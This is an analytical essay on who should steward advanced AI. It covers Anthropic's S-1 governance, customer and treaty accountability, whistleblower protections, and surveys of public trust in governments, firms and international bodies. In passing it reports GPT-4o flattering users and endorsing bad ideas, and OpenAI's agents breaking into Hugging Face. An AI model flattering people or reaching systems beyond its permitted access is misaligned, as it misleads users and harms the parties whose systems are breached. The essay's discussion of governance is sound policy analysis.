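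Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026). A single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, while a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the board (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026). Anthropic set up the trust so that people with no financial stake in the company would elect those directors.

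In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He adds that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left, and that it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. OpenAI's staff and chief executive overruled their board in 2023 by threatening to walk out, whereas Anthropic's founders and employees could overrule the trust by voting. Anthropic's arrangement is defensible, since the founders and staff may know and care more about safety than the trustees do, but it means that the trust restrains them only on matters they don't feel strongly about.

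Financial commitments limit what all of these people can do. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the filing shows $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. If the board paused training, the company would still owe rent on these leases.

Outside investors have the least say at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg can outvote all of them, and at Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares with ten votes each that give them just over half the votes. Neither company has a nonprofit or a trust overseeing its board.

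Stronger shareholders might not help bystanders. Grant and Keohane see little reason to think stockholders will object to conduct that benefits the firm at outsiders' expense. Bostrom suggests that foreign governments could sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public mission. But Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are registered, lets only stockholders bring that kind of suit, and at a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A government could easily afford a stake that size, but a village could not.

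### Taking your custom elsewhere

Customers can change what a laboratory does, sometimes within a day. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o, an older model that many users had grown fond of. They complained and threatened to cancel, and OpenAI restored it for paying users almost immediately. But what customers want isn't always safe. That spring, OpenAI had had to correct GPT-4o for flattering people and endorsing their bad ideas.

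After OpenAI signed its Pentagon agreement in February 2026, many people deleted ChatGPT, and Claude went to the top of Apple's app chart. Within days, OpenAI added a clause on domestic surveillance to the agreement. Its employees and the press were also criticising the deal, so it is unclear how much the lost users influenced the change. If a million people cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, the company would lose $240 million a year, less than 2% of the $14 billion in annualised revenue that Anthropic reported that month.

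Customers who leave a company can sometimes protect people who are not its customers. Grant and Keohane give the example of Nike, which consumers punished in the 1990s over conditions in its contractors' factories. This worked because the harm was visible and continuing, and because a boycott could end it. If an AI model helps someone make a pathogen, customers may have had no reason to leave before then. By that point other people may have the model's weights, and leaving would punish the company without helping the victims.

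Before a disaster, customers' ability to leave may even reward carelessness, because a customer who finds a model's refusals annoying will move to one that refuses less. The customers who leave over safety are also the ones who would have pressed for more of it. Nigeria's railways lost their best critics in the same way.

### Treaties and the strong

Governments that sign a treaty can inspect one another, take complaints to a tribunal, or suspend or expel an offender. Whether an inspection leads to a penalty depends on politics. When the IAEA referred Iran to the UN Security Council, for example, Russia and China could veto any penalty.

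Tribunals look more promising, but a powerful state can disable them. In 2005 Grant and Keohane called the World Trade Organization (WTO) the main exception to the rule that powerful states don't let others supervise them. Its panels hear complaints, a standing body was set up to hear appeals, and a country that wins can raise tariffs on one that won't comply. But from 2017 the United States blocked appointments to the appeals body, which has had too few members to hear a case since December 2019. China complained about American steel tariffs in April 2018, and in December 2022 a panel rejected the American defence that the tariffs protected national security. The United States then appealed, and because the appeals body could not hear the case, the ruling was left without legal force.

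A treaty body can expel a member quickly. The Council of Europe, which upholds human rights treaties, expelled Russia within three weeks of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The war continued, and Russians lost the right to bring cases about new abuses by their government to the European Court of Human Rights. Expelling the United States or China from an AI treaty would similarly free that country from the treaty's limits and inspections. At the United Nations, expulsion needs the Security Council's recommendation, so a permanent member can veto its own expulsion.

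Grant and Keohane conclude that international organisations, which people often call unaccountable, answer to their members more strictly than great powers answer to anyone. The organisations' boards can dismiss their heads, and governments can cut their budgets. The need for other countries' cooperation does more to hold powerful states accountable than any formal procedure. Belfield's plan relies on that need by letting only countries that meet an inspectorate's standards import advanced chips.

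### Slower than the models

| Means | Who can impose a penalty | What they can see | How long it takes | Who has no say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | A country's voters | Public acts, news reports and campaign claims | Two years for the House, four for a president | Foreigners |
| Boards and shareholders | Directors, founders with extra votes, staff who threaten to leave | Whatever managers report to them | Days for a board, up to a year for a shareholders' meeting | Anyone without shares or a job there |
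| Customers | Paying users, above all large businesses | How the product behaves, and the news | Days to months | Bystanders |
| Treaties | Member governments | Declared sites and members' intelligence | Months for an inspection dispute, years for a tribunal | Countries outside the treaty, and weak ones inside it |

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and had reached GPT-5.6 by the following June. A more cautious assumption is that a laboratory releases an important new model every four months. At that rate, it would release five more models in the 22 months that a voter who dislikes a decision Congress makes in January 2027 must wait for the next federal election. The steel case took 56 months to reach a ruling, enough time for 14 models. Of the four means of accountability, only boards and customers can act on a model before its successor arrives, but they have the least reason to consider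 its effects on other people.

Laws also tend to apply late. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues cite a mapping of AI rules in which most apply when companies deploy and monitor systems, after they have made the design choices that are hardest to undo.

Slow institutions can govern fast ones if they set the penalty in advance. Congress could bar the release of any model whose audit was missing or overdue, and voters and courts could then take their time deciding whether the law was a good one. This is closer to Grant and Keohane's idea of a check than to accountability, and it is probably the better tool for irreversible dangers.

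### Courts, reporters and people who talk

Voters, boards, customers and treaty members all depend on information that a laboratory or a government would often rather keep private. Much of it reaches them through courts, journalists and staff. For example, the public did not learn what OpenAI's directors had read before they dismissed Altman until it came out in Musk's lawsuit.

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had made departing staff choose between promising never to criticise it and possibly losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice within days. Some of those people knew more about its safety work than any regulator did. Piper could report the practice only because a few of them were willing to risk the money.

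Informants and campaigners can also be wrong. In 1995 Greenpeace accused Shell of planning to sink an oil installation, the Brent Spar, with 5,000 tons of oil still aboard. The campaign damaged Shell badly before Greenpeace admitted that it had greatly overestimated the oil, and an independent certification body broadly confirmed Shell's figure. An accusation about a secret model would be much harder for outsiders to check. An evaluator with access to the laboratory could show that an accusation was false, as the certifiers did for Shell, or confirm a true one that the company denied.

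Staff need to be able to talk to outside evaluators. California's law on frontier AI protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, or to managers and colleagues with the power to investigate, but it doesn't mention outside evaluators. OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October, one of them reportedly over how he had communicated with the evaluator METR, shows why that omission matters. Legislators could close the gap by adding approved evaluators to the list and requiring them to keep dangerous technical details secret.

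## How trust in states and markets shapes the designs people prefer

Two people can accept the same evidence about governments, companies and international bodies and still want different stewards for AI. They may fear different outcomes or have held different beliefs about governments and companies before looking at the evidence.

### How much a prior can decide

Suppose each steward brings some chance of a catastrophe, such as losing control of the AI, and some chance of abusing the power the AI gives it. The percentages here are invented, and the last three columns add them up with different weights:

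| Steward | Catastrophe | Abuse of power | Equal weights | Catastrophe three times as bad | Abuse three times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National government | 2% | 6% | 8 | **12** | 20 |
| Private firms | 6% | 2% | 8 | 20 | **12** |
| Joint project | 3% | 4% | **7** | 13 | 15 |

Someone who thinks catastrophe is between two-thirds as bad and twice as bad as abuse should choose the joint project. Someone who thinks catastrophe is more than twice as bad should choose the government, and someone who thinks it is less than two-thirds as bad should choose the firms.

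Unlike those three people, real people also disagree about the percentages. Someone who distrusts governments might put the government's chance of abuse at 9%, and the joint project's at 6% because governments would run it. The totals become 11 for the government, 9 for the joint project and 8 for the firms, so this person prefers the firms even with equal weights. Someone who expects a multinational staff to leak might raise the joint project's chance of catastrophe from 3% to 5%, which would put it last.

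Evidence should narrow such differences, but slowly. Suppose a finding is twice as likely if governments are safe stewards as if they aren't. It should move someone who was 20% sure that governments are safe to 33%, and someone who was 80% sure to 89%. The sceptic would need five independent findings of that strength to reach 89%. The historical record contains few findings that strong. Even 81 years without a nuclear catastrophe are consistent with an annual risk of either 1% or 3%.

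### Why people who distrust officials still want rules

Philippe Aghion, Yann Algan, Pierre Cahuc and Andrei Shleifer found in *Regulation and Distrust* (2010) that countries whose people trust each other less regulate business more heavily. People in those countries want still more government intervention, even though they know their officials are corrupt.

People who distrust both businesses and officials can still want regulation because they fear dishonest businesses more. Suppose a dishonest firm would do 100 of harm, and regulation would prevent it but cost every firm 30 in bribes and delay. If one firm in five is dishonest, the expected harm is 20 per firm, so regulation isn't worth having. If half are dishonest, the expected harm is 50, and regulation is worth having despite the corruption. In one economic model, heavy regulation also discourages people from learning to trust one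 another, so a country can get stuck with both distrust and bad rules. Comparisons between countries can't fully separate this effect from other differences in their history.

American opinion on AI looks like the low-trust case. In a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans from late 2025, published by Anthropic (2026), 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, 20% trusted the federal government, and 20% trusted international bodies. Yet 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI. Anthropic is an AI company with an interest in the subject, but it has no obvious reason to invent such a low figure for trust in AI companies.

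Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a poll of 1,690 adults taken in the second half of June, when Anthropic's dispute with the government over Fable 5 was in the news. When asked who should have the final say if a company and the government disagree about safety, 49% chose the government and 15% the companies. But only 30% trusted the government more to judge a model's safety, while 14% trusted Anthropic more and over half chose neither. Many people evidently want the government to have the final say even though they don't expect it to decide well.

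Whether people are more suspicious of government or of big tech can also change within a few years. According to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026), 58% of voters in 2019 thought big government was the greater threat to the country's future, and 35% thought big tech was. By June 2026, 47% chose big government and 52% chose big tech.

Within one country, though, trust in government can go with more support for regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 survey of Americans and found that people who trusted the government more were more likely to support slowing AI development or banning some systems, while people who trusted AI companies more were less likely to. Aghion and his co-authors would expect the result for companies. The result for government suggests that people also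 consider whether the rules will work.

### "None of the above"

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) addresses who should hold advanced AI more directly than polls about regulation do. It reports a survey from March and April 2025 that asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above".

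"None of the above" was the most common answer. Sargent and his co-authors at RAND treat it as having no opinion, but some respondents may have meant it literally, since 78% of the whole sample had just rated oversight of the most capable AI at six or more out of ten. Among people who picked an arrangement, more than half chose one of the two partnerships.

RAND's researchers estimated how people's other answers changed the odds of choosing each option instead of "none of the above", holding age, sex and income constant. Each extra point of importance that someone gave to oversight multiplied the odds of choosing a multinational partnership by about 1.23, so going from five to ten multiplied them by about 2.8. Each extra point also multiplied the odds of choosing the US government by 1.12 and of choosing private firms by 0.91. Each extra point of worry about China leading in AI multiplied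 the odds by 1.14 for the US government and 1.11 for private firms, but made no clear difference for a multinational partnership.

So people who mainly fear an AI catastrophe seem to prefer different stewards from those who mainly fear China winning. Many Americans have both fears. In *AI Governance*, a survey by the American nonprofit Fathom, 83% supported slowing the development of AGI until people understand the risks better. But only 49% preferred international coordination, against 41% who preferred that the United States keep full control, and support for coordination fell further when respondents were told that the United States would be giving something up.

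A weakness of the RAND question is that "manage and operate" combines roles that many proposals separate. Someone who wanted foreign inspectors in American laboratories, but not foreign operators, had no answer that matched that view. Respondents also had to imagine the partners, and a multinational partnership with Canada would be a very different design from one with China.

"Government" is just as vague a category, since people trust some parts of it more than others. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked Americans how much confidence they had in various bodies to develop AI in the public's interest (*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). The military and university researchers ranked highest, with about half of respondents fairly or very confident in each, well ahead of the civilian government. The survey's example of a nonprofit research organisation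 was OpenAI.

Independent experts are now the most trusted, with 43% in Anthropic's survey and 71% in Fathom's. Trust in technology companies was much higher in Fathom's survey, at 61%, than in Anthropic's, probably because Fathom asked about ensuring guardrails and Anthropic asked about making decisions. Independent experts have not yet controlled a frontier model, so they have had no chance to abuse one. If they could block a release worth billions, companies would start lobbying them too.

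*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found AGI almost absent from them. Most respondents in all these polls are probably judging the AI they know.

### Seven countries, and no left or right

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found little sign that people on the left prefer public authority and people on the right prefer private authority. They had predicted this pattern before collecting their data, and it is what we would expect if general views about states and markets drove these preferences.

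In December 2025, 14,239 people in seven countries took part in a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between made-up proposals whose features vary at random, to measure how much each feature matters. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and war. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from AI's harms or to promote innovation, was written by either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

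Safety mattered most. People chose proposals aimed at safety about 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, or roughly 56% of the time against 44%. The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were each only about a quarter as large. They also varied by country:

| Country | Who should write the rules | At what level |
|---|---|---|
| China | Government | National |
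| United States | Government | No clear preference |
| Germany, United Kingdom | Government | International |
| Brazil | Firms, by a small margin | International |
| India, South Africa | No clear preference | International |

The two countries whose people don't favour an international regime would also have to give up the most under it. This is a problem for anyone who cites worldwide support for global governance. People in China may hesitate to rank their government below technology firms in a survey, so their strong reported preference for government authority deserves some doubt.

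To measure ideology, Lundgren and Tallberg averaged answers to questions about income equality, public versus private ownership, and the government's responsibility for people, which is close to a direct measure of trust in states versus markets. People on the left and right made similar choices on all three features. Trust in particular institutions predicted choices better. People with more confidence in their own government preferred government rules more strongly, people with more confidence in technology companies preferred them less strongly, and people who trusted the United Nations leaned slightly more towards international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned these comparisons and call them exploratory.

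Defenders of the ideological account can fairly reply that every proposal in the experiment was a regulation, so nobody could vote for nationalising a company or for leaving it alone. A supporter of free markets who accepts that governments should write safety rules might still oppose a state takeover. The result is therefore better evidence about who people want to write the rules than about who they want to own the models.

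Social position made a bigger difference than ideology. Lundgren and Tallberg compared people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job to people who had none of these. The preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker in the better-off group, and the preference for government over firms was 8.6 points stronger. The officials and executives who will choose a design mostly come from that group.

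### Trust that changes with the president

Partisanship can affect trust in government even where ideology doesn't. In 2024, under Joe Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under Donald Trump, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats felt that way, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). The simplest explanation is that people trust the government more when their own party runs it.

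Democrats' 20-point shift, compared with 9 points for Republicans, could reflect a judgment of policy, since Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI. But confidence in AI companies also split along party lines. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans who were doubtful of the companies fell from 60% to 53%, while the share of Democrats rose from 59% to 65%. Elections don't decide who runs these companies, though several of their leaders had grown visibly closer to Trump.

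People's preference for a design seems steadier than their trust in whoever would run it. Four months after Pew's survey, 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans told Verasight that the government should have the final say in safety disputes. Many of those Democrats must have doubted the government they wanted to give that power to. Their position is consistent if they were thinking of the office rather than its current holder, but people who reason this way should also be able to say which powers they would still grant after the other side won.

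A politician's name can shift support for a design. Verasight asked all its respondents about Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for 50% public ownership, but told only half that it was his. Support among Republicans was 59% without his name and 48% with it. If about a third of the sample were Republicans, chance alone could produce a gap of around eight points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. The 59% support is more surprising, because several conservative writers were calling the plan confiscation.

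### Cultural cognition

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, has a theory, called cultural cognition, of why more information may not bring people together. He thinks people tend to believe evidence about danger when it fits their picture of a good society, and he places them on two scales, from hierarchical to egalitarian and from individualist to communitarian. An individualist who admires private enterprise has a motive to doubt that an industry is dangerous, because the danger would justify restricting it, while an egalitarian who resents large companies has a motive to believe that it is.

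In a 2009 experiment, Kahan and his colleagues asked Americans about nanotechnology, which few of them knew much about. People with opposite values judged it similarly when they got no information. Among those who read the same short, balanced account of its benefits and risks, individualists gave more weight to the benefits and egalitarians to the risks.

In debates about who should oversee AI, the accident at Bhopal or the secrecy around Goldsboro may simply strengthen what readers already think about companies or armies. They can always find a reason why the other side's disaster was typical and their own side's was exceptional.

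Lundgren and Tallberg's result is evidence against applying the theory so directly, since their left and right respondents wanted similar rules. Perhaps opinion on AI in December 2025 had not yet divided, like opinion on nanotechnology before Kahan's participants read about it. This may be changing, since Fathom found that Republicans were the only group to favour national control of AGI over international coordination. The psychologist Sander van der Linden has objected that Kahan's scales largely measure political ideology. If so, a failure to find an effect of ideology on views about AI counts against both ideology and Kahan's worldviews as explanations.

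### What researchers and foreign-policy experts expect

People who know the subject might be less influenced by their prior beliefs, but surveys have mostly asked them about other things. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024 and asked what one thing about AI worried them most. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, while alignment and control made up 4.0% of answers and the concentration of power 3.9%.

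That near-tie is weak support for weighting catastrophe and abuse equally, because a person's greatest worry depends on both how bad something would be and how likely it seems, and most researchers named neither. Only about 5% of the people invited completed the survey, and they answered two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Foreign-policy experts seem to distrust everyone's ability to govern AI. For *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal collected 362 responses between April and June 2026, mostly from people in North America reached through the Council on Foreign Relations. More than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented in 2035, and only 5% thought domestic institutions were keeping pace. Regulatory capture was among their top concerns. They most often picked an agreement between the United States and China as the route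 to a binding global one.

These are forecasts, which can differ from preferences. An expert who thinks a joint project would be the best steward may still argue for licensing companies because she doesn't expect the joint project to exist. Some disagreement that seems to come from trust in markets probably comes only from pessimism about treaties.

### From priors to designs

The writers who have committed themselves to a design show the same pattern more sharply than the public does. Distrusting the same party doesn't lead them to the same answer. Ackerman and the pair of Barnett and Scher all fear private developers, but he would give the AI to the state and they would stop building it. Each prior also has at least one fact that its holders have to explain:

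| Prior | Preferred design | Who holds it | A fact that is hard to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of AI firms are the main danger, and citizens can control a state | Nationalised project | Spencer Ackerman | Americans waited 52 years to see the memo on how close the Goldsboro bomb came to exploding |
| Firms will keep the gains and take the risks unless the public has a vote inside them | Half-public ownership | Bernie Sanders | The agency that inspected BP's well also collected the government's oil income |
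| Officials serve organised interests, and competition restrains firms | Private ownership under general laws | Adam Thierer | Union Carbide settled for about $830 per person on Bhopal's official lists |
| Any single holder is dangerous, and governments can regulate several | Several regulated companies | Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson | The June 2026 executive order left early access to new models voluntary |
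| A host government may seize AI or ignore foreigners, but it respects property | Open global investment model | Nick Bostrom | Singapore's state fund had invested in Anthropic, and Singaporeans still lost Fable 5 |
| Democracies can restrain one another better than voters can restrain one of them | Joint project | Forethought, with growing hesitation | The proposed 52% owner lost over a quarter of its V-Dem score in two years |
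| Rivals will cheat, but inspectors can count chips | Inspectorate | Haydn Belfield | Inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear site twice a year and missed its weapons programme |
| Nobody can yet control the AI, whoever owns it | Halt to frontier development | Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher | The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons, then built a vast secret programme |
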